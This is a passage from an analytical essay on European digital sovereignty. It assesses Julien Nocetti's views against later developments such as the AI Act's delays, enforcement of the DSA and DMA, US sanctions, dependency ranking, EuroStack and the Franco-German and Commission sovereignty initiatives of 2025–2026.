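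His other example was Ericsson, which he said had suffered sanctions over supposed links with Iran. That seems to be a mistake. In December 2019 Ericsson agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle an American case, but the case concerned bribery in Djibouti, China, Vietnam and elsewhere. The settlement shows the reach of American law, but it is poor evidence that the United States used sanctions against a European competitor.

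In August 2025, the Trump administration sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. He said he lost accounts with companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and had trouble with European banks. The sanctions could disrupt his life in Europe because many of the services he used were American or came from banks that needed access to the American financial system.

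The EU has since adopted part of what Nocetti recommended. Under a regulation that has applied since August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state can order companies that offer services in the EU to produce electronic evidence, wherever they store it. This makes it harder for Europeans to object in principle to the CLOUD Act. American sanctions are harder to copy because they draw much of their force from the dollar and American technology. A European law with the same wording would have less effect, so Nocetti's point about material capacity is hard to dispute here.

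### The third way and the AI Act

European leaders often describe their approach to digital policy as a third way. Nocetti places it between a deregulated Californian model, which he thinks leads capitalism astray, and a Chinese model in which the state uses technology for mass surveillance. This alternative to the attention economy and social scoring would rest on fundamental freedoms, but he finds its outlines too vague.

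He had already told the deputies that he was not entirely sure defending values would be enough to give Europe international influence. American and Chinese policies were competing in South-East Asia, India, Africa and the Middle East, where Europe was sometimes largely absent. He warned Europeans against continuing to set themselves above others as defenders of a free world. By 2023 he thought some people saw the defensive side of the European model as anti-Americanism.

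His 2021 criticism of European AI policy is harsher, but he reports it as a "more critical reading" and does not fully adopt it. In this reading, Europe's agreement on ethics only masks the lack of real consensus among member states on industrial policy, investment and training. His source is a set of conversations with European experts in London in September 2019, a year and a half before the Commission proposed its AI Act. The conversations are a useful record of what some experts suspected, but he doesn't name the experts or show that governments used ethics to hide their disagreement.

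The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, imposes strict duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Nocetti objected that the draft was imprecise about when it allowed biometric identification and facial recognition, and that this weakened the EU's moral position. The draft restricted live facial recognition by police in public places, but made exceptions for cases such as missing children and terrorist threats. The final text of 2024 defines these exceptions more tightly and normally requires prior authorisation. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images online. Lawmakers therefore dealt with much of the vagueness but kept the exceptions.

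Nocetti also predicted that member states would divide over whether to base digital strategy on morality alone. This forecast proved good in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general AI models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Choiseul France (2024), a French business think tank, similarly warned that Europe risked regulating from a position of industrial weakness and holding back its own AI.

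The charge that the EU's ethics hides an absence of industrial policy was fairer in 2019 than it is now. CIFE's *La coordination européenne de l'IA* (2025) counts 19 "AI factories", which link public supercomputers with universities and start-ups, and mentions plans for four or five much larger computing centres costing €4 billion to €5 billion each. In October 2025 the European Commission's *Stratégie pour l'application de l'IA* (2025) added a plan for using AI in industry and the public sector. However, even the upper estimate for the computing centres, €25 billion in total, is small compared with American spending.

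Part of the AI Act is behind schedule. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Europe may still have influence abroad, since South Korea has already adopted an AI law with its own category of high-impact systems. But the delay makes it harder for Europe to lead by example, because other countries can't yet see how the central part of the law works.

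Nocetti's opinion of the adopted Act does not appear in any easily accessible source. He was due to debate AI and power with the researcher Benjamin Pajot at the French national library (BnF) on 19 March 2026, according to the library's reading list *L'IA, nouveau terrain du pouvoir* (2026), but no recording or transcript seems to be available. In *Les GAFAM* (2026), a short book on the large digital companies, Nocetti asks whether states should protect themselves from these companies. The publisher's summary covers attempts to regulate or ally with them, but does not give his verdict on the Act.

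### Enforcement under American pressure

In 2021 Nocetti expected two other laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), to become models of digital regulation. The DSA requires large platforms to assess the risks they create and to disclose more about their advertising and moderation. The DMA sets competition rules in advance for the most powerful companies. Nocetti also credited the two laws with harmonising taxation, which neither does.

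In his 2023 introduction, Nocetti proposed the Chinese-owned video platform TikTok as a test of the EU's influence, and noted that American worries about it closely resembled Europe's worries about digital sovereignty. The DSA had some effect, as TikTok made a binding commitment in August 2024 not to offer in the EU a rewards programme that the Commission considered potentially addictive. But the United States didn't adopt Europe's rules. Congress instead passed a law to force a change of ownership, and a mostly American-controlled joint venture took over the American business in January 2026.

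The Commission has enforced its rules against American companies, though cautiously. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. The law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but these were about 0.14% for each company. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

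Eighteen days later, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate from entering the country. Breton had been one of the two commissioners in charge of Europe's digital plans when Nocetti wrote his 2021 article. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II contre la gouvernance du numérique*, describes the bans as part of a wider campaign that includes embassy investigations and threats of tariffs and export controls. The administration also relies on allies in Europe, including far-right politicians and some companies. Washington used to complain mainly of protectionism, but now it also accuses the EU of censorship and questions its democratic legitimacy.

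Nocetti had forecast much of this. He wrote in 2021 that even if the United States regulated Big Tech at home, the White House would oppose every European attempt to penalise it. He expected Joe Biden to pursue hard economic interests behind very polite multilateralism, and Trump later pursued them without the politeness. But Nocetti was too confident about American regulation. He told the deputies that American lawmakers would have no choice but to act within four years and that a break-up of Facebook would not surprise him. Congress passed no major competition law against Big Tech, and in November 2025 the US government lost its case to force Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

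American pressure has had its clearest effect on tax. Nocetti noted that in July 2021 the Commission suspended its plan for a digital tax while Washington sought support for an international agreement on taxing multinationals. He considered that agreement favourable to American companies, and pointed out that Amazon had paid no corporation tax in Europe for 2020 on sales of €44 billion there. The Commission again left a digital levy out of its budget proposals in July 2025, while negotiating with Trump over tariffs.

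The delays to the AI Act are harder to attribute to Washington. American officials wanted looser rules, but so did many Europeans, for their own reasons. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes the delays as part of a broader effort to satisfy European businesses and governments that complain of red tape. The same package would amend the GDPR, Nocetti's best example of European influence.

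Velliet advises the EU to hold firm, because any retreat would damage its credibility and invite more pressure. She also wants it to explain that the DSA requires transparency, not censorship. The fine on X supports this point, since none of the three violations concerned the removal of lawful speech. Her advice assumes that Europe can withstand American retaliation, so she urges it to speed up its work on digital sovereignty and plan for interruptions in digital services.

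## What Nocetti proposes and what stands in the way

Nocetti made his proposals for reducing Europe's dependence at the 2021 hearing, the 2022 seminar and in his 2023 article on foreign policy. He attached no budget or timetable to them. He wants Europe to tackle its most critical dependencies first and to specialise in fields where it is already strong. He also wants it to build digital capacity inside its large industrial groups, and to train and keep more experts. Most of the obstacles he names are political.

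### Ranking dependencies

At the seminar, Nocetti pointed to the more practical approach of the EU's Nordic and Baltic members. According to OFCE's *La décolonisation numérique de l'Europe* (2022), he said these states wanted to keep a European capacity to act and to identify the most critical dependencies, which meant ranking them. In 2023, Nocetti wrote that the EU would defend its technological sovereignty better if it assessed such dependencies closely and responded selectively, while staying open to the world.

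He thought the Commission was moving in this direction. In May 2021 it had published a review of 5,200 imported products, which found that the EU depended heavily on 137 of them in sensitive sectors. About half of those imports, by value, came from China. But the review used customs data, which cover goods and not services such as a hospital's subscription to an American cloud provider, so it missed many of the dependencies that concern Nocetti most.

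A ranking needs at least two measurements: how quickly a buyer could replace the supplier, and how much harm a sudden loss would do in the meantime. The example below is not Nocetti's.

| | Replacing the supplier | Sudden loss | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry's office suite | Months, with several alternatives on sale | Days or weeks of disrupted email and documents | Switch when the contract ends |
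| A hospital's cloud host | Up to a year, because moving records and applications is slow | Cancelled operations and danger to patients within hours | Set up and test a backup with another host now |
| An advanced AI chip | Many years, with no European manufacturer | Existing machines keep running, but new data centres stop | Secure several foreign sources and invest for the long term |

The office suite comes last because it can clearly be replaced. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software in about six months in 2025. The hospital comes first if a government is deciding what to protect this year, and the chip comes first if it is deciding where to invest over a decade. Nocetti's leading example, semiconductors, is relevant only to the investment decision.

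The rows also depend on one another, since a European cloud host still needs foreign chips. Governments would also rank the rows differently, and ranking makes such disagreements easier to see but doesn't settle them. After the Nexperia dispute, for example, a country with a large car industry might reasonably put cheap Chinese chips above both the hospital and the AI chip.

### Niches, standards and takeovers

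At the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2021), Latombe asked whether Europe could take the lead in any technology. Nocetti recommended narrow "niches of excellence", preferably ones that involve technical standards. He mentioned early work on 6G mobile networks, along with cybersecurity, digital identity and algorithms, where he thought Europe had first-rate laboratories and start-ups.

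Standards matter because they determine how products connect. A company whose method becomes the standard can collect royalties and release its own products early, while its competitors have to adapt, as European cloud providers did to Amazon's storage commands. Nocetti observed that standards, once a matter for specialists, had become highly geopolitical within about five years. This proposal also addresses a weakness he saw in regulation. At the seminar he said that the EU's rules made it something of a referee, and that referees don't win in international relations. Ericsson and Nokia, by contrast, can help write the 6G standard and then sell equipment that uses it.

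Europe can lead in a niche such as digital identity and still depend on foreign phone software. EU law requires member states to offer citizens a digital wallet for official documents, built to common European specifications, by the end of 2026. Most people will open it on a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software.

Nocetti also wanted Europe to defend specialised companies against predatory buyers. He said foreign competitors had recently bought major cybersecurity companies, but did not name any. He may have been thinking of the French companies Alsid and Sqreen, which the American companies Tenable and Datadog had agreed to buy a month earlier. EU governments have exchanged information on sensitive foreign investments since October 2020, but each still decides for itself whether to block a sale.

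Nocetti told the seminar that European start-ups rely heavily on American and Israeli venture capital and struggle to grow while staying European. If governments turned foreign buyers away and no European buyers came forward, start-ups would find it even harder to raise money, because founders and investors put money into them partly in the hope of selling.

### Industrial groups instead of a European Google

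Latombe also asked whether Europe should combine its medium-sized companies to reach a critical size. Nocetti replied that every attempt at a European Google had failed and that imitation was pointless. He preferred to build digital capacity into existing large groups in defence, aerospace and rail. He didn't name any, but such groups are attractive because they have capital, engineers and customers around the world.

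The record of Thales, a French defence and aerospace group, shows that an industrial parent can provide money and legal protection but doesn't guarantee a competitive product. In 2023 Thales bought the American cybersecurity company Imperva for $3.6 billion, the kind of expansion Nocetti had in mind. Its record in cloud computing is less encouraging. In 2012 it joined the telecoms company Orange and the French state in founding Cloudwatt, a national cloud provider that attracted few customers and closed in 2020. Thales now controls S3NS, which offers a cloud service under French law but runs it on Google's technology.

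In November 2025 the French and German governments announced a partnership with SAP and Mistral. Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) describes plans for financial management software for public bodies, with AI that checks invoices, drafts texts and helps citizens with forms. This follows Nocetti's advice only loosely, since SAP was a software company from the start, but it gives Mistral's models a route into administrations that might never have bought them separately.

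The Bundesbank (2026) is more ambitious and cites Airbus, the consortium through which Europe caught up in aviation, as a precedent. It points to a world IT market worth $5.6 trillion and argues that Europe could produce leading technology providers if it also harmonised its digital market. But Airbus is a better model for chips or data centres than for a search engine. It sold expensive aircraft to a small number of airlines, several of them state-owned, whereas an online platform has to win millions of users who have little reason to leave the service their friends or suppliers already use.

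Nocetti's own approach carries the opposite risk. European companies already spend most of their research money improving established products, especially cars. Digital projects inside these companies may serve the existing business well without ever becoming separate businesses.

### Training and keeping experts

Nocetti told the deputies that human capital was probably among the most underestimated parts of digital sovereignty. He divided the problem into training experts, keeping them and attracting others from abroad, and said that the United States had long experience of this. At the seminar he added that American and Chinese research laboratories were multiplying in Europe in sensitive fields such as AI and quantum computing. A French researcher can therefore work for an American company without leaving Paris.

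The laboratories Nocetti worried about also train people. The three founders of Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, had worked for Google DeepMind or Meta, and one could argue that the company would not exist without those laboratories. Europe's benefit from this training depends on whether researchers can later find the money and computing power to start ventures there. The European Commission has since committed €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract researchers from abroad.

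None of this works quickly, and Nocetti said at the seminar that Europe had to accept "losing time". The economist Sarah Guillou said at the same seminar that governments can either digitise fast with suppliers from outside the EU or take the time to build a European industry. Governments have usually chosen the faster option.

### Disputes among member states

In Nocetti's account, the main political obstacle is disagreement among member states. Some don't support European strategic autonomy at all. Its supporters disagree about its scope and ambition, and above all about relations with the United States. Governments that rely on American troops fear that a dispute over cloud services could spread to defence.

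He saw the confusion in the Commission's plans. Its Digital Compass, a strategy for 2030 published two days before the hearing, disappointed him because it lacked geopolitical ambition and used the term "digital sovereignty" only once. He also thought the message was blurred further by an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen from Angela Merkel and the prime ministers of Estonia, Finland and Denmark.

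France has a particular problem because strategic autonomy began as a French idea. Nocetti reported that some partners suspected Paris of wanting to dominate the debate, or at least to set its terms.

### French and EU digital diplomacy

French diplomacy had reinforced the suspicion. Since 2017 France had hosted a major international technology event almost every year, including Tech for Good and VivaTech, and had received American executives at Versailles. Nocetti said some neighbours watched with amusement, and critics in Germany and Italy saw France promoting itself at the expense of a European approach. He gave France credit for supporting the Christchurch Call against online hate after the 2019 attack in New Zealand.

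His main complaint was the poor follow-up after the events. He considered the Paris Call of November 2018, a set of principles for security in cyberspace, the most important product of French digital diplomacy, but officials and experts outside Europe told him they knew little about it. He blamed poor "after-sales service" and a diplomatic service that lacked the means to follow so many initiatives.

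The EU was no better organised. Its diplomatic service was divided by region, while the commissioners for the internal market, innovation and competition each handled some digital questions. National governments kept their own powers and had very different levels of experience. Nocetti concluded that European digital diplomacy carried too little weight against the United States and China.

This has improved somewhat. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022, and since December 2024 the Commission has had a vice-president for technological sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen. But competition and trade still belong to other commissioners, so a dispute with Washington over an American platform can involve three or more commissioners.

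### Trump, Biden and Trump again

Nocetti told the deputies that Donald Trump's chaotic first presidency had at least forced Europeans to face their weaknesses. He feared that Joe Biden would lull them back into the old transatlantic consensus and make them forget their differences with Washington over tax and data transfers. He also expected Biden's officials to be far more experienced negotiators than Trump's.

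On those two subjects he was largely right. The EU's digital tax stalled, and the Commission approved a new agreement on data transfers in 2023. But the EU kept legislating while Biden was president, adopting the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the first Chips Act and the AI Act. Europeans were more willing to write rules than to switch suppliers, and the American share of the cloud market barely changed.

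Trump's return pushed Europeans to act, as Nocetti would have predicted. Within ten months France and Germany had called a summit on digital sovereignty, and in November 2026 Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition to Washington's plans for closer cooperation on AI. But his argument also implies that if Europeans act only when an American president frightens them, their effort may end with that presidency, long before a new chip industry could be ready.

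### EuroStack and the case for resilience

EuroStack's promoters argue that Europe can't pick just a few dependencies to deal with, because each layer of technology relies on the ones below it. A European AI model that runs on an American cloud, for example, remains exposed. The plan that Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone published in 2025 therefore covers seven layers, from raw materials and chips to cloud services, software and AI. It would cost about €300 billion over ten years.

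This is a serious objection to a strategy of niches, as the digital wallet shows. But EuroStack's budget is also a serious problem. It is €30 billion a year, or a little over €4 billion for each layer, a small fraction of what the largest American companies are spending on infrastructure. EuroStack's supporters have a stronger case on public purchasing, where European suppliers could gain customers without a large new budget.

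Others care less about who owns the supplier than about whether the service keeps running. They recommend second providers, open formats and tested exit plans. The German internet industry association eco (2026) opposes blanket country-of-origin rules and would judge providers by whether they meet specific requirements. A fire at an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg the day before Nocetti's hearing supports this view. It destroyed the centre, and some customers without backups permanently lost their data even though their host was French.

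A backup does not protect against a foreign court order, and it works only if another provider can take over. Resilience therefore requires some of the European capacity that EuroStack would build. Nocetti's selective approach can combine backups where failure would be dangerous with investment where no alternative exists. It is the most affordable of the three approaches, provided governments can agree on the list.

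### The Berlin summit and the joint definition

France and Germany prepared for the Berlin summit with a joint economic agenda in August 2025. Agence Europe reported that Emmanuel Macron linked sovereignty to having industrial solutions and admitted that Europe was dependent on others for cloud technology. The two governments then hosted the summit on 18 November to mobilise investment and align national and EU funds, according to Digital Watch's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025).

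The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised the federal administration "sovereign digital workplaces" within three years. Heise's *Sovereignty Summit* noted that he left open whether Germany would phase out Microsoft Office. Parts of his chancellery already used openDesk, a German alternative closely related to the French state's La Suite Numérique. In the illustrative ranking above, dependence on office software is the least critical of the three dependencies but also the easiest to reduce.

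At VivaTech in June 2026, the French and German governments published a common definition of digital sovereignty as the capacity to develop, use and control technology in an "independent, self-determined and secure manner" (BMDS, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität*, 2026). The wording combines the French vocabulary of sovereignty with the German one of self-determination, a difference Nocetti had pointed out in 2022.

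The governments set out six dimensions:

- enforcing European conditions and law
- mastering technologies
- creating economic value in Europe
- protecting data
- being able to change suppliers
- keeping infrastructure running

Requirements rise with the risk, and strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. France and Germany also plan a common framework for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies. The plan resembles Nocetti's approach, but that is not evidence that he influenced it. He had cited a 2020 brief on critical dependencies by Daniel Fiott and Vassilis Theodosopoulos, so the idea was already being discussed.

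The paper is not binding, excludes defence and commits nobody to new spending. Its flexibility may help attract other member states, but it could also let a government excuse almost any supplier by pointing to strengths elsewhere. Fermigier (2026) is broadly favourable in *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*. He co-chairs the CNLL, a French association of open-source companies, and says the governments adopted several points that the CNLL and partners such as EuroStack had long defended, but ignored others.

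### The Commission's package

Two weeks before the joint paper, the European Commission presented its own measures, which comprise a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in energy (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Von der Leyen said they were needed to keep hospitals, power grids and other services running, which is an argument about critical dependencies.

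The sums listed in Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) look closer to EuroStack's ambitions: €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres and €100 billion for cloud and AI. But these are mostly targets for investment that the Commission hopes to mobilise, much of it private. Open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years.

According to the new chips proposal, the first Chips Act concentrated too much on giant factories. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) lists advanced design, packaging, materials and industrial demand among the areas the first Act neglected. Intel had already shown the risk of relying on a few very large projects when it abandoned its planned Magdeburg factory in 2025.

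The cloud proposal comes closest to turning Nocetti's ranking into law. Member states would assess the sovereignty risks of the cloud services public bodies use and follow common rules when buying them, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, doubt that the proposal would change much. It has four levels of assurance, and a public body could require a higher one only for activities that contribute to public order. About 70% of public activities would stay at the lowest level. American companies could still take part in "sovereign cloud" services at the second level, and the assessment doesn't cover hardware. In the illustrative ranking, a hospital might therefore get a safer host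 without any assessment of the chip underneath. These are good reasons to amend the text, though a selective policy has to leave most activities at the lowest level.

Other critics think the act goes too far. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Members of the European Parliament presented their report on the proposal in November 2026, but Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

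European countries are also going beyond niches. In December 2026 Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reported an agreement to set up a joint public-private laboratory for the most advanced AI models. The lab is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of just over €1 billion, less than Mistral alone raised in September 2025.
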